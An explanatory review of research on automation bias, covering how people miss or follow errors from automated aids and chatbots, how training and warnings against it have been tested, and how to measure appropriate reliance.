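# Training against automation bias: what reduces it and how long the effect lasts

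## What automation bias is and what training is meant to change

Automation bias is people's tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of finding and weighing information themselves. An aid is any automated system that gives alerts, diagnoses, recommendations or answers to a person who then makes the decision. Examples include drug warnings in hospital prescribing software, fault-diagnosis systems in control rooms, spell-checkers and chatbots. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues named the tendency in the 1990s, when they studied pilots in simulated flight. Researchers have since found it in medicine, process control and ordinary information search.

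Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, observe that designers tend to blame automation bias errors on careless users and to treat training as the natural defence. They warn that training does not address every cause. Whether it can help depends on why a person accepts bad advice, which is less obvious than it seems.

### Two errors

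Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because an automated aid did not flag it. For example, someone types "form" for "from" in a letter, sees no red line under the word, and sends it. A commission error happens when a person follows wrong advice from the aid, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a no-entry sign.

People also miss things without an aid, so it takes a comparison to show that the aid is responsible. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment in which eighty students did a set of flight-like tasks on a computer, tracking a target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid did not announce six of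 the events, and the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of them, while the students without the aid missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong directives. Over the whole session, though, they still gave more correct responses, about 89 in 100 against 84 for the unaided students.

Results are similar in prescribing, where the stakes are higher. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe from lists of medicines for fictional patients. Each list held one medicine that would harm the patient. With no alerts, the students missed the harmful medicine in 49.1% of scenarios, and correct alerts cut this to 8.3%. When the software failed to flag the harmful medicine and raised a false alert on a safe one, they missed the harmful medicine in 77.8%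 of scenarios, more often than with no alerts at all, and wrongly left out the safe one in 64.3%. All the students had been told beforehand that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check against the drug reference built into the software. These are not hospital error rates, since the software made both errors in a third of the scenarios.

Experience only partly protects people from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures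 were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Omission errors may become harder to notice as aids take over more of the screening. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial on pharmacy software, describes systems that suppress alerts they rate as low-risk. It argues that pharmacists using such a system can come to treat the absence of an alert as confirmation that the prescription is correct. The editorial presents no measurements to support this, but the silent-aid results from the prescribing experiment are consistent with it.

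### Complacency and appropriate reliance

Complacency means checking or monitoring an aid less than its real reliability warrants. Alberdi and colleagues report Neville Moray's objection that the term blames operators when the fault often lies in the tool. They also cite Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who argue that a busy operator may know the aid is imperfect and still depend on it to save attention for other work. Under the definition used here, proving complacency requires knowing how reliable the aid is and how much effort a check would take. Infrequent checking or an occasional error is not enough.

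Not every error of this kind comes from too much trust. In breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, Alberdi and colleagues found that some readers did worse on some cases with the software, and that this could happen even when readers said they mistrusted it. One explanation they propose is that dismissing false alarms leaves readers less time to search the rest of the image. Teaching these readers to be more sceptical would not solve that problem and might make it worse.

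In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more made less use of the evidence behind its verdicts. The correlation was −0.29, so differences in trust were associated with only about 8% of the variation in the use of evidence. This is weak support for training that aims only to lower trust.

The better aim is appropriate reliance: accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) breaks this into four outcomes, according to whether the advice is right and whether the person follows it. Following wrong advice is the commission error. Going against right advice is underuse. With a third row for the aid that says nothing, the possibilities are these:

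| What the aid does | The person goes along with it | The person decides otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Gives right advice | Appropriate reliance | Underuse |
| Gives wrong advice | Commission error | Appropriate reliance |
| Stays silent about a real problem | Omission error | The person catches the problem |

Underuse matters when judging training, because a person who rejects everything the aid recommends will never make a commission error. In the prescribing experiment, a student who had learned to ignore alerts would have gone back to missing about half of the harmful medicines.

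### Three ways to follow wrong advice

Suppose a false alert tells a doctor that a safe medicine is dangerous, and she doesn't prescribe it. She may not have opened the drug reference, or may have opened only some of the relevant pages. She may have looked at the right page without noticing that it contradicts the alert. Or she may have read and understood the page but followed the alert anyway. Each case ends in the same commission error, but they almost certainly need different remedies.

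Early research considered only two of these possibilities, failing to check and discounting what one has seen. Skitka tried to separate them with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. The scenario told them how often each source was right, and they chose which engine to shut down. If people discount whatever contradicts a computer, the students should have favoured the computer, but their average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), and most choices went to whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from failing to check. But because the scenario gave the students the contrary information and made sure they understood it, it could not test whether people sometimes look at such information without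 taking it in.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a laboratory experiment in Berlin in which 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor, the student had to identify the cause and send the right repair order. Three groups of 14 had an aid that named the fault, and the groups differed in how much of the repair the aid also handled. A fourth group of 14 worked without an aid.

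The experiment could record checking because the readings (tank levels, flow rates, history graphs) stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. For each fault, the researchers had worked out which readings a person needed to confirm or reject the diagnosis, usually two to four, plus some control actions for the hardest faults. They could then tell from the log whether a student had checked fully before sending the repair order, and how long each reading had taken.

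The students spent a four-and-a-half-hour session learning the system and passed a test on its faults. Those with an aid then practised with it and were told that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they must check its diagnoses before acting. The aid was right throughout practice and for 18 faults in a row in the experiment itself, and then it gave a false diagnosis.

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the false diagnosis. The rate did not differ significantly with how much of the repair the aid handled. The fault was not hard to identify, as 13 of the 14 students without an aid got it right.

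Seven of the 18 students who missed the error had skipped some of the necessary readings or actions. The other 11 had opened everything they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but still sent the wrong repair order. The 18 spent significantly less time on each reading than the students who caught the error, although the two groups had not differed in this way while the aid was right. When the readings stopped matching the diagnosis, the students who caught the error slowed down, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. They were still carrying out the check they had learned, but apparently without paying attention to what it showed.

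Pace alone cannot prove this, so Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 other students. This time the simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the false diagnosis, and the student had to report which readings they had opened and what those readings were. Eleven students followed the false diagnosis. Six of them had not checked fully. Four had opened every necessary reading but could not correctly say what they had seen, and three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, when the flow had been much lower. The remaining student reported the contradiction accurately but could give no clear reason for following the aid. Eleven cases are few, and students may have misremembered the readings to fit the decision they had just made. Still, 73 of the 77 students who caught the error could recall everything they had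 checked, so the questions were not simply too hard.

Medical students show a similar but less clear pattern. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) examined the computer logs of the prescribing experiment. Even when students had opened the reference that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% still followed the alert. Those who made this error spent 23.6% of their time on the task reading references, compared with 29.7% for those who made no error. It is impossible to tell from the logs whether students read the reference inattentively or discounted what it said. The difficulty of the task also explains some of the errors, since among students working without alerts, 35% of those who opened the right reference still missed the harmful medicine.

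The same logs suggest that omission errors happened mostly because students didn't check the reference. Without the alert software, students opened the reference for the harmful medicine in 47.1% of scenarios. When the software was running but gave no alert about that medicine, they opened it in 15.4%.

How often each of the three ways occurs will depend on the setting. The Berlin students had long training and an explicit warning. In the first experiment, they opened on average 93.5% of the necessary readings while the aid was working properly, so most of the remaining errors had to come from something other than a skipped check. People using a chatbot at home are in a different position. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos with an AI assistant available, and in 41.9% of cases they asked the assistant without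 watching the part that held the answer. After the assistant began to give deceptive answers, the share who asked it and then checked the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones. Most participants were not checking at all, so a lesson that got them to check would be useful.

Telling people to check would have done very little for the 11 students in Berlin, who had already been told to check and did. In Skitka's work, telling participants that they must verify every directive did not reliably reduce commission errors. To help such people, training has to change how they check, for instance by having them decide beforehand which reading would prove the aid wrong.

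### What trainers have tried

Training against automation bias uses several methods. Instruction tells people about the bias, how often the aid errs, or their duty to check. Failure exposure shows trainees real errors by the aid during practice, in the hope that they will check its output more carefully afterwards. Feedback comes after the decision. Outcome feedback tells people whether they or the aid were right in a given case, while reliance feedback tells them how often they followed wrong advice or refused right advice. Reasoning courses, mostly for clinicians and pilots, teach people to recognise and correct systematic errors in their own thinking, which in medicine is called cognitive debiasing. Verification lessons teach people how to compare an aid's output with independent information before acting on it. For chatbots, this includes leaving the answer to see what other sources say.

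Anyone choosing a type of training needs to know whether it works on a test soon afterwards, whether the effect lasts after weeks or months of correct advice have given people reason to relax, and whether it carries over to failures, aids and tasks that the training did not include. The last question matters in practice because the next wrong diagnosis will probably not resemble the one used in training.

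## How to test whether training worked

After a course, trainees can know more about an automated aid and be more wary of it, but still follow its next wrong diagnosis. To find out whether training has changed their decisions, a trainer has to watch them work with the aid and compare them with untrained people.

### Setting up the test

A test of training needs an untrained comparison group. People get better at a task simply by doing it, so improvement between sessions is weak evidence that the training worked. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random and give the comparison group everything except the part of the training being tested. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) taught two groups of students to run a version of the Berlin life-support simulation and warned both that the diagnostic aid could fail. Only one group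 experienced failures during practice. Because both groups had received the warning, it could not explain a later difference between them.

The test cases should include right advice as well as wrong, to show whether people reject advice they should follow. If the aid gives alerts, they should also include problems it fails to flag. People must be able to find the errors. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which follow no pattern. If all the errors are random and undetectable, people do best by always following an aid that is more accurate than they are on average, and never following one that is less accurate, so training them to judge each case would be pointless. A trial run with people working without the aid will show whether the cases can be solved.

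The trainer also needs to record how thoroughly people verify the aid's diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues measured what share of the readings needed to check a diagnosis each student opened. On the first nine faults, when the aid was still right, students who later rejected a false diagnosis averaged 0.89, while those who followed it averaged 0.49. The trainer should also ask people what they saw, as Manzey and colleagues did in their second experiment.

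A test on the day of the training only shows what people do while the lesson is fresh. A later test should follow weeks or months of ordinary work with an aid that is nearly always right. Such tests are rare. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and concluded that researchers have paid little attention to how reliance develops over time. Testing half of each group early and the other half late is best, because an early test in which the aid fails could itself act as a refresher.

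Finally, people should face a task that the training did not cover. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, students who had practised with missed alarms followed a false diagnosis about as often as the others did, and 74% of all the students followed it. If the study had tested only missed alarms, the training would have looked like a general remedy. Testing a new kind of failure in the same aid is easier to arrange than testing a different aid or a different job.

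### The first failure

Trained and untrained people are best compared at the aid's first failure in the test, because after that the untrained people have met a failure too and start to behave like the trained ones. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) report in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the Berlin experiment with 88 students, that nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed its false diagnosis at the end of the session, compared with two of the 44 who had met one false diagnosis at the start. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, a large difference between the groups at the first missed alarm had almost disappeared by the second.

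The automation should fail at the same point in the session for both groups. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), more people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten, though not on every task.

A first failure yields only one yes-or-no result per person, so a study needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in commission errors from 20% to 10%. Most laboratories recruit far fewer. Verification scores help because the trainer can collect them on every case before the first failure. Later failures are still worth including, but the trainer should report them separately.

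Another way to get more data from each participant is to withhold the answers during the test. Someone who never learns that the advice was wrong has less reason to rely on it less. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot. Those who saw the right answer after each conversation came to follow a helpful chatbot far more than an unhelpful one (67% against 21%). Without the answers, the unhelpful chatbot still persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one. Several wrong cases in a row may therefore do little to train the comparison group if nobody reveals the errors. This will not work for an aid whose mistakes quickly become obvious, such as one that recommends a repair that fails.

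### Trust ratings and self-rated literacy

Asking people how much they trust the aid measures their attitude, not whether they rely on it, though it takes much less work than testing their behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people can have either trust or reliance without the other. For example, a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that the advice is the best option available.

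In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI system also followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.43, which leaves about 82% of the variation in following advice unexplained. Jones and colleagues likewise found that ratings mostly matched behaviour, yet people who rated a consistently wrong chatbot at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability still followed it on 61% of final trials. In the Berlin experiment, trust fell sharply after an early false diagnosis and then partly recovered as the aid gave correct ones. The amount of checking did not change significantly over the same period, so the ratings alone would have suggested that the lesson was wearing off when behaviour showed no clear sign of it.

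Self-rated AI literacy is a worse substitute. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies in which people both rated their own knowledge of AI and took a test of it. The correlation was 0.055, and the data were compatible with no correlation. All three studies came from one research programme, but *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also found weak correlations among 288 teachers, ranging from 0.07 to 0.24 for different parts of the two measures. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), an evaluation of a school workshop, students' self-ratings predicted neither how they used a chatbot nor how well they did on the task.

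A knowledge test is better than a self-rating. Verí describes a test whose scores predicted performance on AI-supported tasks better than people's estimates of their own proficiency did. But a person can know how chatbots produce false statements and still not check the statement on the screen.

### Accuracy before and after wrong advice

Suppose a trainee gives the right answer on 40% of the cases where the aid is wrong. That could mean the aid misled her, or that the cases were hard and she would have got most of them wrong anyway. The trainer can separate the two by asking for her answer before showing the advice and again afterwards.

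Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, builds this into a set of measures called the Resilience Stress Test. For cases where the advice is wrong, marked by the minus sign, the formulas are:

- B⁻ = right first answers ÷ all cases with wrong advice
- CP⁻ = right final answers ÷ all cases with wrong advice
- Δ⁻ = CP⁻ − B⁻

B⁻ is accuracy before wrong advice, CP⁻ is accuracy after it, and Δ⁻ is CP⁻ minus B⁻. A negative Δ⁻ means accuracy fell after people saw the advice.

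Liu applied the formulas to data from earlier experiments. In one, 244 people without special expertise each made 24 judgements about art, and the AI was wrong on five. On those five, accuracy fell from 51.2% before advice to 34.0% after it, so Δ⁻ was −17.2 percentage points. In a similar experiment with 223 people who averaged 15.5 years of experience in dermatology, accuracy when the AI was wrong fell from 51.0% to 43.9%.

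In a trip-planning experiment, people answered before and after seeing advice. On wrong-advice cases, final accuracy ranged from 20.9% to 72.1% across six versions of the task, but most of the differences were already present in the first answers. Average accuracy was 47.3% before the advice and 45.7% after it. Without the first answers, some versions might have seemed to make people much easier to mislead.

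Two further ratios, which Liu takes from Schemmer and colleagues, describe how people used the advice when it contradicted them:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and someone who judged advice perfectly would score 1 on each. In the art experiment, people averaged 0.31 on the first ratio and 0.67 on the second. The dermatology group averaged 0.10 and 0.85, so they kept most of their right answers but rarely let the AI correct a wrong one. The ratios are reliable as group averages but much less so as scores for individuals. In the art experiment, each person saw five cases with wrong advice and got about half the first answers right, so their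 self-reliance score (the second ratio) was based on only two or three decisions.

People who were better at resisting misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. In the art data, the correlation between accuracy after wrong advice (CP⁻) and accuracy on the 19 correct-advice trials was −0.42. For Δ⁻ it was −0.61. Skill at judging art would have made people better at both, so the negative correlation suggests that many of those who resisted bad advice were ignoring advice in general. The correlation was weaker in the dermatology data. These correlations compare different people, so they do not prove that training someone to resist bad advice will make that person worse at using good advice. They are a good reason to check, and Liu recommends reporting performance under normal conditions alongside performance under wrong advice. More accurate self-assessment does not guarantee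 resistance to bad advice either. In another of the datasets, a logical-reasoning tutorial made people's estimates of their own scores more accurate but did not measurably improve their answers when the advice was wrong.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that asking people for a first answer may anchor them to it, and that many real decisions include no such step. If trainees will see the aid's output straight away at work, the test should show it straight away too. A third group working without the aid can then provide the average accuracy before advice. The two ratios can't be calculated, because nobody knows what each person would have answered alone.

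### A worked example

Suppose an aid is right on 950 of 1,000 cases. Before training, people accept 60% of its wrong advice and 98% of its right advice. Training cuts these figures to 40% and 90%. Judged on wrong advice alone, this result is impressive because people make a third fewer commission errors.

After training, people accept wrong advice 20 times instead of 30, which prevents 10 errors, but they also refuse right advice 95 times instead of 19, which adds 76 refusals. Whether the training helped depends on what happens after a refusal, because some people will work through the case themselves and still reach the right answer. In the table, every refusal of wrong advice counts as a right answer, which makes the training look better.

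| Refused right answers that people recover by their own check | Errors before training | Errors after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 115 |
| 80% | 33.8 | 39 |
| 90% | 31.9 | 29.5 |

If r is the share recovered, there are 30 + 19(1 − r) errors before training and 20 + 95(1 − r) after it. Training therefore reduces errors only if 76(1 − r) is less than 10, which means r must be above about 87%. That is a lot to expect, since students in the prescribing experiment caught only about half of the harmful medicines when they worked without alerts.

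Even if people who refuse right advice never reach the right answer on their own, the training is still worthwhile when accepting wrong advice does more than 7.6 times as much harm as refusing right advice. A hospital might accept more refusals of right advice for a drug that can kill, but it should make that choice knowingly and count the time that the extra checks take.

The same training would look far better in a typical experiment. Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, tested people on hotel reviews where the AI was right exactly half the time. With 500 wrong and 500 right pieces of advice, the training in the example would prevent 100 commission errors and add only 40 refusals. Experimenters include many wrong cases for a good reason: they need enough of them to measure anything. But overall accuracy in the experiment is a poor guide to accuracy at work, so readers should apply the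 acceptance rates for wrong and right advice separately, using the aid's real error rate.

### Suspicion and discrimination

The trainees in this example became more suspicious but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two changes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to advice by treating the acceptance of right advice as a hit and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. Discrimination, written d′, measures how far apart the hit and false-alarm rates are. Response bias, written c, measures how readily a person accepts advice, whether right or wrong. It is negative for people who tend to accept and positive for people who tend to refuse.

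The usual formulas are d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. In the example, c rises from −1.15 to −0.51, a large shift towards refusing advice, while d′ falls from 1.80 to 1.53. If the trainees had become more suspicious with no loss of discrimination, they would still have accepted about 94% of the right advice. If they had rejected more of the wrong advice while still accepting 98% of the right advice, d′ would have risen to 2.31, and they would have avoided the same 10 errors without making any new ones.

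Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these changes. Schoeffer and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which an aid is right 70% of the time and two different interventions each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. After the first, people follow less advice than before, and the advice they follow is all correct. After the second, they follow 90% of the advice, and the advice they reject is all correct, so they catch none of the aid's errors. Their accuracy improves only because they agree more often with an aid that is usually right.

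*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a similar result for written explanations added to an AI's advice. The overall score for appropriate reliance rose by 2 to 4 percentage points, but the explanations' effect did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues found a more promising result when they highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict on each hotel review. When their first answer was wrong, people adopted right advice more often (38.9% with highlighting, 29.6% without). They kept right answers against wrong advice about as often (69.5% with highlighting, 71.9% without).

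Trainees may also start out trusting the AI too little. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks including skin-cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy and the detection of fake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgement, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to switch in either case, although the AI was right in 77% of all cases. More suspicion would probably have made their decisions worse.

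## Telling people about the bias and about the aid's error rate

The quickest training takes a few minutes of talk or a line of text on a screen. A trainer can explain automation bias, instruct people to check the aid's output, warn them that it makes mistakes, or tell them how often it is right. None of this gives people practice in catching errors, but it takes so little time that even a small benefit could justify it, provided people do not start refusing good advice as well.

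### A lesson on the bias and an order to verify

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested the first two of these together, and Skitka's NASA report gives the details. The experiment used the same flight-like task and monitoring aid as the earlier one. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to watch the instruments and did multiplication problems as a stand-in for other duties. As before, the researchers told everyone that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Over four simulated flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

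The students received one of three sets of instructions. Some were told that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and others that they must check every directive. A third group was also told to check every directive, but had a short lesson as well. It explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described omission and commission errors, and taught the students to avoid both by watching the instruments even when the aid is silent and checking what it recommends. Half of the students in each group also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive. The students practiced for five minutes before the test.

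| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of six | Share |
|---|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| You must check, plus the lesson on automation bias | 2.59 | 43% |

Skitka reports that the lesson group made significantly fewer commission errors than either other group, and that the order to check made no significant difference by itself. Counting a solo student as a crew of one, there were 96 crews, or about 32 for each instruction. Going by the spreads Skitka gives, the gap between the lesson and the ordinary instruction is about three times its standard error (the amount such a gap typically varies by chance), but the gap between the lesson and the bare order is only about one and a half times its standard error, which is weaker evidence of a real difference. So the lesson and the order together very probably helped, but how much of the benefit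 came from explaining the bias is uncertain.

Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and neither the instructions, the "Verify" prompt, nor a second crew member made a significant difference to these omission errors. A second crew member didn't reduce commission errors either.

The lesson also covered omission errors but failed to reduce them, likely because nothing prompts people to use what they have learned when the aid misses an event. When a directive appears on the screen, they can check it against a gauge. To catch a missed event, they have to keep scanning the instruments for the whole flight, which is the work they thought the aid was doing for them. In Skitka's earlier experiment, the students who felt most strongly that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map also missed the most events.

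The students were tested only minutes after the lesson, so its success doesn't show whether the effect lasts. Skitka's report also gives no figures for how often each group followed the aid's correct directives, so it is unclear whether the students became better at spotting wrong directives or just less willing to follow any of them.

### The 2010 review

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Their evidence on instructions came mainly from simulated flights, in Skitka's experiment with crews and a companion study in which professional pilots kept making the same errors. People often repeat the conclusion as if it applied to training in general.

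The review and the experiment are compatible because an instruction can reduce the bias without preventing it. After the best of the three instructions, students still followed 43% of the wrong directives and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. In the Berlin experiments, too, many students followed a false diagnosis after a clear warning that the aid could fail.

Even so, the review shows that instruction can have some effect. A fall from 64% to 43% is useful if wrong directives are dangerous and checking them takes only a glance, as it did here. The evidence also covers only a few minutes of instruction just before a task, which is a weak form of training. The failure of such brief instruction to stop omission errors does not show whether weeks of practice with feedback would stop them.

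### Stating how accurate the aid is

A warning that an aid is imperfect leaves people to guess how often it is wrong. In Skitka's earlier experiment, the aid gave correct directives 94% of the time, but the students estimated about 82%. They followed most of the wrong directives even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. Telling them the true figure would have corrected their estimate, but it would hardly have made them more careful.

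In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how stating a model's accuracy affects people's trust in it. They gave 1,994 people recruited online information about forty real speed-dating meetings. For each meeting, people predicted whether the participant would want to see the date again, then saw a computer model's prediction and could change their answer. Some people were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases. The model's predictions were the same for everyone. After twenty meetings, people saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

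Before this feedback, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than the other participants did. Those who had read 60% or 70% did not differ measurably from those given no figure. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that disclosing a low accuracy figure will make people careful.

The stated accuracy also had much less effect once people had seen how the model performed. It accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the feedback, and about 1.4% afterwards. Paying people ten cents for each correct answer made no measurable difference in either half.

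How much of the effect remains depends on how well people see the model perform. In a second experiment, with 757 people, the stated accuracy was either 60% or 90%. When the model then got all of the first twenty cases right, people who had read the higher figure still followed the model more. When it got only 55% of them right, the difference disappeared. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used stated figures further apart, 50% and 90%, and the stated figure kept some influence even after the model performed poorly. The accuracy people observed also mattered, whichever figure they had read. Based on the pattern of changes in the first two experiments, Yin and colleagues suggest that people compare the model's score with their own and trust the model more if it has done better, unless it has fallen well short of its stated accuracy.

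These results cover how often people followed the model, and Yin and colleagues do not separate its right predictions from its wrong ones. A single accuracy figure can shift people's response bias, but it is unlikely to improve their discrimination between right and wrong predictions much, because it applies equally to every case and does not show which ones are wrong.

Accuracy figures still help people who cannot judge individual cases to decide whether to follow the aid at all, but the figures have to reflect the cases those people see. Developers usually measure accuracy on a set of test cases, and Yin and colleagues point out that these may look very different from the cases people meet in practice. If a hospital quotes the vendor's 95% for an aid that is right 85% of the time on its own patients, it will train its staff to rely on the aid too much, at least until they notice the lower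 accuracy.

### Warnings on chatbot answers

The most widely read instruction about automation bias is probably the line under ChatGPT's answers: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Two recent experiments tested that exact wording, and neither found that it changed what people did.

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT, with or without a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. They changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it.

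The title claims more than this result can support. The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so no advice was right or wrong, and the experiment cannot show whether the warning affected commission errors. The students also already gave the advice only about half the weight that people in earlier advice experiments typically gave, which left little reliance on the advice for a warning to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them.

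Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, studied only misinformation. In their first experiment, 603 American adults read an article. For most, it was a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, written by ChatGPT. Some read the standard ChatGPT warning after the article, while others read a 174-word explanation of why AI text can be biased or false before it. Everyone then rated statements about the economy and their trust in AI-generated information.

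The warning had no measurable effect on trust or on how far people relied on the article. The longer explanation lowered people's trust in AI information generally, but they relied on this article about as much as before. In a second experiment, correcting the article's claims after people had read it reduced its influence, but the influence disappeared only when people got both the explanation and the correction. So people can learn that AI text is often unreliable and still not apply this to the text they have just read. Correcting the claims works better, but it requires someone who already knows what is wrong, and a person using a chatbot alone has no such person to help.

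*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports the only one of these experiments that separated right advice from wrong, and its result is more favourable. In it, 400 people answered two hard logical-reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then read advice from a language model and answered again. For a quarter of them, the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information, since the model might not know their full situation.

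The table covers only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. In the jar task, "good" advice is closer to the true count than the person's own estimate, and "followed" means the person moved more than halfway towards the advice. The last column gives d′, calculated from the rates that Bo and colleagues report.

| Task | Version | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | d′ |
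|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | No reminder | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Reasoning | Reminder | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Jars | No reminder | 80% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Jars | Reminder | 74% | 53% | 0.57 |

On the reasoning questions, people who saw the reminder followed bad advice less often and good advice no less often, which is what a trainer wants. On the jar task, they followed both somewhat less often, and their ability to tell good advice from bad did not change. The differences on the jar task could easily be due to chance, but they resemble the general suspicion described in the previous section.

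It isn't clear why the reminder would have worked even on the reasoning questions. It was the same for every answer, so it didn't show which ones were bad, and people could not look anything up. They may have reread the argument more critically, although they spent about as long on the advice as people without the reminder. The improvement in the ratio of good to bad advice followed had a p-value of 0.04, but this was one of 36 comparisons between the three altered versions of the advice and the plain one, and a few such results could be expected by chance. Final accuracy on the questions did not differ significantly.

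Bo and colleagues also doubt that a fixed reminder would keep working, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears every time. Each participant in their experiment saw the reminder only four times, whereas someone who uses a chatbot at work may see it thousands of times, nearly always under an acceptable answer.

### What to put in a notice

People given only a general caution still don't know which cases to doubt or what to do about them. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people deal with AI errors while trying to get something done, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Cabrera, Perer and Hong got a more promising result in an experiment that gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. In three kinds of task, people with the descriptions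 found more of the system's errors and relied on it more appropriately.

Telling people which kinds of case an aid tends to get wrong should help them find its errors. Suppose, for example, that an aid is wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases, and 30 of those errors fall among 100 blurred images. A user who knows only that the aid is 95% accurate must check all 1,000 cases to find the errors, or check at random. If they also know about the blurred images, they can check those 100 cases and cover 60% of the errors. They can also accept the aid's advice on the other 900 with more confidence, since it is right on about 98% of them.

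The second question, how to check, has better evidence. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions using a language model. People relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones when the answers came with links to sources, but relied more on both right and wrong answers when they came with an explanation. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to check. A notice that names the page, reading or record to consult should work more like a source, though Kim and her colleagues tested links inside answers, not written notices.

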